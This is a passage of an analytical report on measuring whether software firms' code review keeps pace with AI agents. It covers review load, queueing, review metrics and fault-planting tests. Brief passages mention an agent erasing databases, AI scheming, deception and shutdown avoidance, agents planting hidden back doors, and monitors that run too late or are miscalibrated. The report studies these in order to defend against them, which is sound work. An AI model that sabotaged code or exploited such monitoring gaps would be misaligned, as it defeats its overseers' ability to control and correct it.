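# Early warning signals that an organization is losing control of AI-accelerated change

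## What it means to lose control of change

An organization that runs software controls what its systems do largely by deciding which changes to accept. A change is any edit to code, configuration, data or a research pipeline that alters how a system behaves. When people wrote all the changes, they wrote them roughly as fast as colleagues could read them, so someone else could review each one, though not always carefully. AI agents can now produce changes faster than people can review them. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human input, and one engineer can keep several working at once. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code. At such companies, AI also makes changes to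 the experiments and training runs that produce the next AI systems, a practice known as AI R&D automation.

A firm could triple the number of changes it makes and stay in control of its systems if its checking kept pace. While everything still seems to work, it is hard to measure whether checking has kept pace.

### One change, from request to rollback

Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants the payment service to retry failed card charges sooner. She gives the task to an AI agent, which reads the surrounding code, edits two files, runs the tests and writes a short explanation. She submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change that others check before it merges into the shared code. Automated tests run on it, a second AI system may comment on it, and a human reviewer approves it or sends it back. After the merge, a release puts the new code into live use, where monitoring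 tools check for errors.

Suppose the shorter wait makes the service charge some customers twice, and nobody notices. A fault like this, which passes every check and reaches live use, is an escaped defect. When complaints force the engineers to respond, the firm has an incident, which is an unplanned failure or degradation of a live system that needs a response. The quick remedy is a rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change. A rollback restores the old waiting time, but it doesn't refund the customers who were charged twice. Some errors can't be reversed at all. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) includes among these the database erasures by an agent from the software company Replit.

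People can step in at several points along this path. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found that they set limits before an agent started, planned the task with it, watched it work, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning as it worked, so they relied heavily on the final review. They had to repeat that review after every correction, because an agent that fixes one line may alter others. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. The developers were also experienced, heavy users of agents, who ought to know the tools' weaknesses better than most.

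*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to reconstruct how a generic AI lab might run a coding agent. In its model, the decision to merge is the only point where four separate influences meet: the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the standing review rules, and a risk score from the system that monitors agents. The score may arrive too late to affect the decision, because Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that runs after an agent's session has ended, when the change may already have merged.

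At the end of this process, the firm's records show an approval. It may be an approval without inspection, where nobody examined the change closely enough to find a fault, but it looks the same in the records as a careful approval.

### Oversight and the oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it to get the desired outputs. By this definition, a reviewer who rejects every tenth change at random is not providing oversight, because the control is not informed. Neither is an engineer who knows the payment service thoroughly but has no say in what ships.

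From this definition they build four quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it: expertise, working hours, monitoring tools. Achieved oversight is how much actually takes place. The oversight gap is then

*oversight gap = oversight demand − achieved oversight*

Capacity limits what an organization can achieve, but it is not part of the subtraction because organizations often stop short of that limit. Chan and colleagues name cost and negligence as reasons. Reviewing takes hours that could go into new features, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed settled for review that was efficient rather than thorough. A firm can therefore employ all the experts it needs and still have a wide gap, which hiring more would not close.

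Automation can widen or narrow the gap. Agents produce more work per hour that needs checking, they may make more errors than people, and engineers who stop writing code lose the detailed knowledge that lets them spot mistakes. But agents also leave detailed logs, take over routine work, and can help with checking. A company can also monitor an agent continuously, which few employees would accept. Chan and colleagues leave the net effect open and propose metrics that AI labs could use to measure it.

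They also decline to put an absolute figure on demand, because people differ over how much speed they would give up for safety. A software firm can get a rough figure by setting a fixed standard for itself. Its review load is the hours of checking that the changes arriving in a period would need to meet that standard, and its review capacity is the hours of competent checking available in the same period. The weakness of this measure is that a firm can halve its measured load by halving its standard.

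A hypothetical firm has 50 engineers, each with 5 hours a week for review, when it adopts AI agents. To keep the example simple, the firm releases every change separately.

| Each week | Before agents | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 250 | 750 |
| Review needed per change | 48 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Review load | 200 hours | 600 hours |
| Review capacity | 250 hours | 250 hours |
| Change failure rate | 5% | 6% |

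Before the firm used agents, it had 50 hours of review time to spare. Now it is at least 350 hours short, even if engineers spend every available hour on review. The change failure rate, which is the share of releases that cause a failure needing immediate repair or reversal, has risen by one percentage point, so a manager who saw only that last row would think little had happened.

### Three ways to lose control

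In AI safety, "loss of control" often means something more drastic than a shortage of reviewers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Carlucci and colleagues use a lower threshold for labs that use agents internally. They consider control lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-mediated changes in time to prevent serious harm. Under that definition, a stop command that takes effect an hour after the damage counts as a failure, even if it works perfectly.

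*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to deal with obstacles. On this account, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, and they can lose it by degrees or over only part of their work.

The simplest way to lose control of change is for more changes to arrive than people can check. The invented firm is already in this position. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. The firm may not notice the problem, because unreviewed changes need not pile up. If reviewers spread their 250 hours over 750 changes, they can spend 20 minutes on each and approve everything by Friday.

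Checks can also stop finding faults, even when reviewers have plenty of time. Carlucci and colleagues describe how an agent's explanation travels with its code, so that the reviewer ends up confirming the stated intent. In the payment example, the reviewer reads that the wait is shorter, confirms that it is, and never asks what happens when the first charge was merely slow. Tests can also become less effective if agents write them as well as the code and later agents use both as a guide, because a systematic blind spot then spreads into the tests that should expose it. Monitoring can become unreliable as soon as a new model is introduced, because engineers calibrated the monitors to the old one.

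Carlucci and colleagues derived these patterns from published descriptions of how labs work, and have not confirmed that any of the patterns occurs in practice. The interviews lend some support. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, and an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Nobody counted how many faults slipped through because of these habits.

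Finally, people may no longer be able to explain, stop or undo what is running. One interviewee called their understanding of agent-written code "very surface level" and spent quite a while working out how to change something like a font size. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They conclude that approval without comprehension is meaningless. This is slightly overstated, because a reviewer who cannot follow a change can still test it and reject it if it doesn't work properly. But such a reviewer cannot tell what else the change will do, or which of the last hundred changes to reverse when the service fails.

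Stopping a system depends on procedure as well as understanding. Carlucci and colleagues describe how an order to shut down an agent comes too late because sign-off takes too long or the warning sits in a queue. They found that the labs' published documents name an authority empowered to expand a model's deployment but none empowered to reduce it, though the labs may have one they haven't announced.

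Overload makes hasty reviews more likely, and hasty reviews let in code that nobody understands. But each of these failures can occur without the others. They affect different parts of the loop that Chin and colleagues describe (its capacity, its sensing and its power to intervene), so a measurement that detects one failure can miss the others.

### When an AI system works against its operators

An organization can lose control of change even when no AI system is working against anyone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes between passive and active loss of control. In the passive kind, AI decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or people stop overseeing them because they trust them. In the active kind, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both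 as loss of control.

Most research has been on active loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven warning indicators, including scheming, deception and attempts by an AI system to avoid shutdown. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies relevant to AI systems that seek power and judged loss of control to such systems "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They did not cover passive loss of control. Neither paper offers much help to a firm that wants to know whether its code reviews still work.

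The two problems overlap in code review. A fault that an agent plants on purpose arrives in a pull request just as an honest mistake does, and a review too shallow to catch the double charge is unlikely to catch a hidden back door. Chan and colleagues count ordinary defects and attempts at subversion separately, and warn that the count of subversion attempts could be far too low because AI systems may evade detection. A report of no sabotage is therefore weak evidence when it comes from a firm whose checks have stopped finding faults.

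### Leading and lagging indicators

Chemical plants faced a similar measurement problem decades ago. The British Health and Safety Executive's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) notes that failures discovered after a major accident often surprise senior managers who believed their controls were working. Many companies counted only failures, so they learned of a weakness only after something had gone wrong. Audits can also be too infrequent to catch rapid deterioration.

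A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, while a lagging indicator records harm that has already happened. The guide uses more practical definitions, in which a leading indicator comes from routine checks that essential activities happen as intended, and a lagging indicator shows that a control has failed to deliver its result, even if nobody got hurt. It calls for one of each for every critical control. For code review, the leading indicator might be the share of merged changes that were reviewed to the firm's own standard, and the lagging indicator might be the number of escaped defects.

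Hopkins (2009) showed in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that the guide applies these labels inconsistently. He found that its examples fall into three types: measures of checking activity, faults that the checks uncover, and failures in use. A plant can test all its alarms on schedule and find many of them broken, or fall behind on testing while every alarm works. By the same reasoning, a record that colleagues reviewed 100% of changes measures activity, not whether those reviews could have found anything.

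Whether an indicator leads or lags also depends on which event it is compared with. An escaped defect lags behind the review that missed it but may come well before a much worse outage. Hopkins thinks it is more useful to ask whether the events happen often enough to form a rate. Before the explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP relied on figures such as working days lost to injury, which mostly reflect falls and vehicle accidents. Meanwhile, the refinery had numerous fires and several hundred leaks in a single year. Leaks are a lagging indicator by most definitions, but they would have served as a warning.

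Detecting a fault late does more harm when changes come faster. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators among the ways sensing fails. For example, at the invented firm, a fault that takes four weeks to surface used to have 1,000 later changes on top of it. Now that the firm uses agents, it has 3,000, some of which will depend on the faulty code.

A leading indicator needs a record of moving before organizations lost control and staying steady in organizations that kept it. A jump when AI agents arrive is not enough, because the same jump can occur where control holds. The number of changes triples at the invented firm, but it would also triple at a firm whose checking had kept up.

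## Comparing the rate of change with the capacity to review it

Dividing review load by review capacity is the simplest way to tell whether checking has kept up with change. At the invented firm, the ratio rose from 0.8 (200 hours of load over 250 of capacity) to 2.4 (600 over 250) after it began using agents. At any ratio above 1, the firm cannot check everything to its own standard, however it arranges the work.

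The division is easy, but it is harder to get two honest numbers to divide.

### Measuring the load

Counting changes when someone proposes to put them into effect makes more sense than counting lines of generated code, because developers throw much of that code away. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a finding from SWE-chat, a study of coding sessions, that only 44% of the code agents produced survived into commits (saved versions of the code). For most code, counting proposed changes means counting pull requests. But a firm that counts only pull requests will miss changes that engineers make directly to settings on a live system.

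Changes also differ in how much checking they need. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* covers 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams. The median pull request changes 26 lines when developers work without AI, 96 when they work with AI assistance, and 89 when an agent does all the work and opens the pull request itself. But size is only a rough guide to review effort. The payment change touched two files and charged customers twice, while hundreds of lines of translated menu text may need only a quick look.

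AI-written code may also need more checking. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. If review time at the invented firm rose by the same percentage, the load would be 671 hours and the ratio would be 2.7.

A firm can allow for these differences by sorting changes by risk and timing some careful reviews of each kind. The invented firm's 750 changes might divide like this:

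| Kind of change | Changes a week | Careful review of each | Review load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 400 | 15 minutes | 100 hours |
| Ordinary | 250 | 60 minutes | 250 hours |
| High-risk | 100 | 150 minutes | 250 hours |
| All | 750 | 48 minutes on average | 600 hours |

The average is still 48 minutes, but the high-risk changes alone would now use up every hour the firm has.

The timings must come from reviews deliberately done to the firm's standard, not from everyday records, because reviewers hurry when they are under pressure. If they spend 20 minutes on each of the 750 changes, the records show 250 hours of work and a ratio of exactly 1. The ratio would still be 1 if the number of changes doubled again and reviewers spent 10 minutes on each.

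### Whose hours count

Review capacity means hours of competent human checking, so a firm measuring it has to exclude reviews by bots. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company where bots accounted for about 38% of the review records. A firm that counted all those records as human work would badly overstate how much reviewing its people did.

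Reviewers are also competent only in the parts of the system they know. Suppose that only 10 of the invented firm's 50 engineers know the payment service well enough to review it, and that together they have 50 hours a week for review. If payment changes already needed 75 hours of review a week before agents arrived, the ratio for that service was 1.5, while the ratio for the whole firm was a comfortable 0.8. The firm-wide ratio can hide such a shortage, so it is worth calculating the ratio separately for each part of the system, starting with the parts where a fault would do the most damage.

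It is less clear whether to count review by the engineer who gave the agent its task. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that she is an independent second reader if the agent is the author, but is reviewing her own work if the agent is a tool. Independent review has become more common with agents under the first interpretation and has sharply declined under the second. A firm that used to require a second person should not count her hours as review capacity, because she may review the work with the same misunderstanding that went into her request.

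### Why waits grow before the hours run out

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the number of open changes with how long they stay open:

*average number open = arrivals per day × average days open*

The invented firm used to receive 50 changes each working day. If each stayed open for one day, about 50 were open at any time. If the firm later found 100 open while still receiving 50 a day, the average time a change stayed open had doubled to two days. Little's law holds regardless of the order in which reviewers handle changes, as long as changes leave about as fast as they arrive over the period.

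Little's law doesn't predict how long the wait will be. For that, the simplest model has one reviewer who takes changes in the order they arrive. Changes arrive at random, and review times vary widely around their average (they follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones). If *r* is the ratio of load to capacity, the average wait before a review starts is

*r / (1 − r)* review times

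The table compares this with the same model for two reviewers who share a queue.

| Load as a share of capacity | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 review times | 1.8 review times |
| 90% | 9 review times | 4.3 review times |
| 95% | 19 review times | 9.3 review times |

With 48-minute reviews, a single reviewer's queue grows from 3.2 working hours at 80% load to 15.2 at 95%. The reviewer still has spare time on average, but idle time on a quiet morning can't be used in the afternoon, when six changes arrive together. As the load rises, the reviewer has less spare time to clear each bunch before the next one comes.

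With 50 interchangeable reviewers, the average wait would be about a quarter of one review time even at 95% load, so a large pool can run much closer to its limit than a small one. Few firms have such a pool, since only a handful of people usually understand a given piece of code. Reviewers also have other work and don't start the moment a change arrives, so real waits are longer than the formula predicts.

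Uneven arrivals and review times also lengthen the wait for review. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), a simulation of software teams, compares its review queue with the Allen–Cunneen approximation, which allows for several reviewers. In that approximation, the wait is proportional to the sum of two measures of unevenness, one for arrivals and one for review times. Agents can raise both. An engineer who gives agents ten tasks in the evening may submit ten pull requests in the morning, some trivial and some enormous.

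Repairs add to the load too. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team in which AI cuts the human time each task takes but lengthens the average wait, and it counts repairs as extra work that past tasks create. If one in ten changes needs another change to fix it, the load rises from 80% to 89%, and the wait for the single reviewer doubles from 4 review times to 8.

### When the load exceeds capacity

The formula no longer applies at a ratio of 1, because the queue then has no stable length. At the invented firm, 250 hours of review time allow about 312 careful reviews a week, but 750 changes arrive. If changes keep arriving at that rate, the firm can let the excess wait, review everything faster, or merge some changes without review. The table shows what its records would look like after four weeks.

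| Response | Extra open changes | Minutes per reviewed change | Share merged unreviewed | Age of oldest open change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the excess wait | 1,750 | 48 | 0% | 2.3 weeks |
| Review everything faster | 0 | 20 | 0% | No increase |
| Merge the excess unreviewed | 0 | 48 | 58% | No increase |

If the firm holds to its standard, the backlog grows by about 437 changes a week. A change submitted at the end of the fourth week would wait more than five weeks for review, and engineers would complain long before that. With either of the other responses, the queue looks healthy. A flat queue can therefore be a worse sign than a growing one, because a growing queue means the firm is still holding changes back until someone has checked them.

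At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

At first the strain was visible in merge times. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took about 66 hours or more from first commit to merge. That threshold fell in early 2026, but for pull requests with a review comment written by a person, it was still about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because the share of merged pull requests with such comments fell from a peak of about 48% to 21%, as the company sent more of its work through AI review and automatic approval.

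This is good evidence that AI can raise load faster than capacity, and that an organization can hide the strain by diverting changes around its reviewers, but much weaker evidence that the company was about to lose control. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones. That measure would miss many defects and incidents, and the data cover only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. Some of the approvals without comments may also have come from reviewers who read the change carefully and had nothing to say.

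A firm that tracks its queue should also track the other measures in the table, though each has a weakness. Minutes per change are usually calculated from timestamps, so a review left open during a break looks more thorough than it was. The share of changes merged without review will be too low if the firm counts approvals given without inspection as reviews. The age of the oldest open change can reflect a forgotten draft, but it is still useful because reviewers who take the easy changes first can keep the typical wait short while the hard ones wait for weeks.

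The usual dashboards can miss those stuck changes. In July 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub began reporting the median time from a pull request's creation to its first review. According to GitHub's *Add review cycles and time to adoption phases in the usage API* (2026), the measure covers only merged pull requests, so a change that has waited six weeks isn't counted until it merges.

### How long AI-written changes wait

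The most widely quoted figure comes from LinearB, which sells tools for measuring software teams and automating their reviews. Its "pickup time" is how long a pull request waits for someone to start reviewing it. At the 75th percentile, the point that a quarter of pull requests exceed, the times were:

| Who wrote the pull request | Pickup time | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer without AI | 201 minutes | 252 minutes |
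| Developer with AI help | 496 minutes | 194 minutes |
| Agent working alone | 1,055 minutes | 382 minutes |

Pull requests that agents opened themselves waited 5.3 times as long for review to begin as those that developers wrote without AI. Once review began, it took about 1.5 times as long for agents' pull requests, but less time than usual for those that developers wrote with AI help.

Many articles instead give 4.6 times, but they attribute it to different sources. LinearB uses it on the web page that advertises its report, a few lines from the 5.3 figure, and adds that reviewers handle AI pull requests twice as fast once they start. Neither claim matches the times in the report. The software company Opsera (2026) announced the same 4.6 on 29 January 2026 as a finding from its own research on more than 250,000 developers. Nijat, in *Code Review Is Now the Bottleneck*, credits it to Opsera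 alone. Neither LinearB's page nor Opsera's announcement defines the wait or states whether the number compares averages, medians or something else. The 5.3 figure is the one to use because it comes with a definition and a percentile.

Even that figure doesn't show that AI authorship causes the delay. In the podcast *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, LinearB co-founder Dan Lines gives a more ordinary explanation. He says reviewers like to help a colleague who is waiting, and nobody is waiting in the same way for an agent's work. LinearB adds that firms often give agents low-priority jobs.

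He and colleagues made a closer comparison, between AI-written pull requests and others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones waited only about 15% longer for a human to respond, then took about 20% longer to finish. A developer presumably wanted most of these pull requests merged, so they are best compared with LinearB's middle row, where the wait was 2.5 times as long. On this evidence, much of LinearB's gap comes from differences in the work and who owns it.

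In the projects that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* examined, agents' pull requests spent less time in review than people's, and 50.2% received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects quickly closed pull requests that people wrote with AI, mostly without explicit review. These results are compatible with LinearB's, since a change can wait a long time and then get little attention, or skip both the wait and the review.

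Before a firm compares its own waits with any of these, it has to decide when a wait starts and ends. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, notes that people may open a pull request before it is ready for review, so part of the measured wait may be writing time. Bots can distort the end time. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the median wait for a first AI review was between one and five minutes, so a firm that installs a review bot could cut its "time to first review" from hours to minutes without any person reading a change sooner.

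### Raising capacity

Firms often respond to a long queue by making something else faster. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 for parallel computers, shows why this can disappoint. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of software development. If the share is 30% and agents make that part ten times as fast, development as a whole becomes 1.37 times as fast. If writing and testing took no time at all, it would be only 1.43 times as fast.

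The law applies to a single job passing through every step, but a firm works on many changes at once, so its slowest step limits its weekly output. At the invented firm, that step is review, which can handle 312 changes a week to standard, 25% more than the 250 the firm made before. If the firm merges 750 a week with the same people working the same hours, it cannot have reviewed them all to that standard, even if its records show that it did.

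CircleCI's *The new reality of software delivery* (2026), which draws on more than 28 million automated workflows, describes teams writing far more code while fewer changes reach live use. According to figures from the report quoted by Larridin, another vendor of measurement tools, the median team's activity rose 15% on branches where developers prepare changes and fell 7% on the main branch. That looks like a bottleneck after the code is written, but the cause could be failing tests rather than slow reviews.

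The most direct remedy is to spend more time on review. To get back to a ratio of 0.8, the invented firm would need 750 hours of review a week, or 15 for each engineer instead of 5. That may be realistic if agents now do much of the writing, although most engineers would not enjoy that much reviewing. Larridin warns against adding reviewers before finding the cause of the delay, because unclear ownership or a slow test system would still hold changes up.

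The firm could also try to shorten each review. With 250 hours, it would have to meet the same standard in 16 minutes per change instead of 48. Automated tests can take over part of the checking if they are good evidence on their own. *Beyond Code Generation* raises the question of what independent evidence is left if one model writes a change and another approves it. So far, AI reviewers don't seem to have made the volume feel more manageable. Among the 2,590 people surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 82% had used AI for review, and they reported slightly more difficulty with review volume than those who had not. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to ask AI for help.

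The standard advice is to keep changes small, which helps reviewers follow each one and prevents a huge change from holding up everything behind it, but it may not reduce total merge time. In a talk published by IT Revolution, LinearB reported that pull requests of more than 600 lines take 3.5 times as long to merge as those of 50 lines or fewer. By these figures, splitting one large pull request into 12 small ones would raise the total merge time to about 3.4 times the original. Merge time isn't the same as reading time, however, and large changes may merge faster per line because nobody reads them closely.

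A firm can save review hours by routing changes according to risk, with automated checks handling the routine ones and people reviewing the rest. In *Code generation is faster than ever, but shipping value isn't*, Pearson reports that the restaurant company Yum! Brands automated 35.8% of its pull requests and saved 321 developer hours a month. Pearson works for LinearB, which sells this kind of automation. At the invented firm, automating the review of all 400 routine changes would remove 53% of the changes from people's workload but only 100 of the 600 hours, and the ratio would still be 2.0.

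Routing also depends on recognizing risk before anyone has read the change. A two-file edit that shortens a waiting time looks routine, and an automatic filter could easily have approved the one that caused the double charge. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may merge without human review, and monitoring which code people no longer look at. Without a list made in advance, the firm's records would not distinguish changes it chose not to review from changes it had no time to review.

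## Testing whether reviews still find faults

When a firm's ratio of review load to capacity is below 1, reviewers have time to check every change, but they may still miss the faults. Its review records offer some clues. Better evidence comes from giving reviewers changes with known faults and counting how many they catch, or from having two people review the same changes separately.

### Signs of approval without inspection

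A firm can calculate each figure below from its review records. A shift in the direction shown may mean people have started approving changes without inspecting them, but it can also have a harmless cause.

| Sign in the records | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| More merges with no review | People read the changes without leaving a trace, or the firm chose to exempt low-risk changes |
| More approvals with no comment | The changes were fine, or reviewers raised problems in conversation |
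| Fewer minutes per line | More of the lines are ones that a tool generated or an engineer merely moved |
| Fewer faults found per review | The code improved, or automated tests now catch the faults first |
| A larger share reviewed only by AI | The firm deliberately sends routine changes to an AI reviewer |

A firm that tracks minutes per line needs some idea of what is too fast. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) classed a review as hasty if it went faster than 200 lines an hour. At that pace, a 96-line pull request, the median size for developers working with AI help, takes about 29 minutes. A reviewer at the invented firm who spends 20 minutes on it covers 288 lines an hour.

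McIntosh and colleagues measured the time from upload to approval, which includes any time a change spent waiting. The measure therefore misses many hasty reviews, but those it flags are very likely to be hasty.

McIntosh and colleagues also tested whether signs like these are associated with later defects. They studied four releases of three open-source projects (Qt, VTK and ITK), all from before AI agents wrote code. For each component, they compared the reviews before a release with the defects developers fixed in the six months after it. Components with a lower share of reviewed changes tended to have more defects, but this share helped explain defects in only two of the four releases. In one release of Qt, 222 of the 254 components with defects had a recorded review for every change.

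Among components where every change had a review, those with more changes accepted without discussion had more defects in all three releases with enough data. Hasty reviews and self-approval were each linked to more defects in only one release. The largest estimate was five extra defects in a typical Qt component where at least 84% of the changes were approved only by their own authors.

This is evidence that a review indicator can give early warning, because the poor reviews came before the release and the defects surfaced after it. It doesn't show that poor reviews caused the defects. Some of the least-discussed components kept Qt compatible with an older version, and McIntosh and colleagues suggest that the team's attention may have moved to newer features. Neglect could explain both the lack of discussion and the defects. A few extra defects are also much less serious than a loss of control.

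### How people review AI-written changes

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted the recorded reviews of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular projects on GitHub.

| Review on record | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| By AI only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| By AI and people | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

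About 84% had no recorded review or a review by AI alone, and 15.9% showed some human participation. Among the 12,975 with any review, people and AI both took part in 31.1%. (The paper's text gives 40.3%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

These figures may understate how much review took place because, as Duma and colleagues point out, maintainers may have inspected some changes without leaving a comment. The study also counted pull requests rather than merges, so some of the unreviewed ones may never have entered the code. More importantly, in projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's showed human participation. The low overall figure therefore probably reflects how these projects work more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

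In the same projects, however, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on human-written ones. Some of the remaining comments are just "thanks" or "looks good to me". A firm that uses comments as evidence of inspection should leave out both kinds.

Human review of agents' work has also become more common since 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same share as for human-written ones. But some of these reviews were not independent. The developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent reader.

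More reviews don't necessarily mean more scrutiny in each. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of their reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. The median time from a pull request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, so a manager who looked only at elapsed time might have thought reviewers were being more careful.

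Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had grown used to approving. The same projects didn't approve more human-written pull requests over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that the size of the pull requests didn't explain the rise in approvals either. But the agents may have improved. Yu and colleagues treat the drop in comments as evidence against that explanation, but it is weak evidence because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how many faults the pull requests contained.

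Reviewers say they have become stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 64.9% initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If they could not verify part of a change in time, 43.9% would block an AI-written change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Only 23.8% said good tests most often persuaded them to approve AI-written code, compared with 41.0% for human-written code.

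*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which draws on the same survey, shows the pressure on those standards. Since AI-written pull requests became common, 77.8% of respondents had seen more pull requests needing review. The survey also asked about refactors, which are meant to reorganize code without changing its behavior. Without further explanation, 52.3% would probably accept a human-written refactor that passed the automated tests, but only 19.7% would probably accept an AI-written one that did.

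The survey relies on what people say they do. Reviewers may well hold AI-written code to a higher standard in principle but approve more of it when they are busy. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labeling the code as AI-written made no detectable difference to their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

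Reviewers may also look for the wrong things. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents duplicated existing code more often than people did, while reviewers' comments on agents' work were more often neutral or positive. It suggests that reviewers check whether the code works and overlook the duplication. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* goes further, saying that reviewers "feel better about approving" such code. But *More Code, Less Reuse* measured the emotion in comments, which could reflect politeness or indifference as easily as confidence. It also covered only one project, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026).

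### Planting known faults

A firm can find out how many faults its reviewers catch by planting some. A coordinator outside the review team takes an ordinary pull request, adds a fault that would matter in live use, and records what it is. Reviewers know that the firm does this, but not when. If they find the fault, the coordinator removes it and the review carries on. If they approve the change, an automatic block stops the merge so that the fault never goes live.

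Old escaped defects are a good source of realistic faults. Faults made up for the test tend to be ones people already know to look for. The invented shop could plant a version of the mistake that charged customers twice, perhaps in a different service so that nobody recognizes it.

If the firm plants 20 faults over three months and reviewers catch 12, the catch rate is 60%, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. The firm would need to plant nearly 100 faults in each period to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%. A small firm is better off using the test to find large failures, such as a team that catches almost nothing.

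The same test gives a rough estimate of how many real faults reviewers miss. If reviewers caught 60% of the planted faults and also found 30 real faults in the same changes, those changes contained about 50 real faults, and reviewers missed about 20. This assumes that reviewers catch real faults as often as planted ones. The estimate will be too low if the planted faults are easier to find.

The firm also needs to test reviewers on sound changes. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of this kind on AI-written scientific code, with 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes. Automated checks stopped 18 of the defects, and one AI model acting as reviewer stopped 46 of the other 47. But it also rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes, more than any other model in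 the test. At least one model rejected no sound changes, and the fewest defects any model caught was 31.

Anyone scoring the test should also check the reason for each rejection. In the astrophysics test, the AI reviewer rejected two of the 46 defective changes for reasons other than the planted defect. A human reviewer's general comment that a change "needs more tests" should not count as finding the defect.

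Reviewers who know about the test may look harder for faults. This is welcome, but it means the catch rate won't represent reviews done after the firm stops testing. Reviewers may also hunt for planted faults instead of real ones, especially if managers use the results to rank them. The faulty code must be hidden from other agents, because GitHub's guide warns that agents copy what they find in a codebase, including mistakes.

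### Estimating missed faults from two reviewers

A firm can also estimate how many faults its reviewers miss without planting any. Suppose Ana and Ben review the same set of changes without discussing them. Ana finds 20 faults, Ben finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Ben therefore found half of Ana's faults. If he finds half of all faults, his 15 imply a total of 30:

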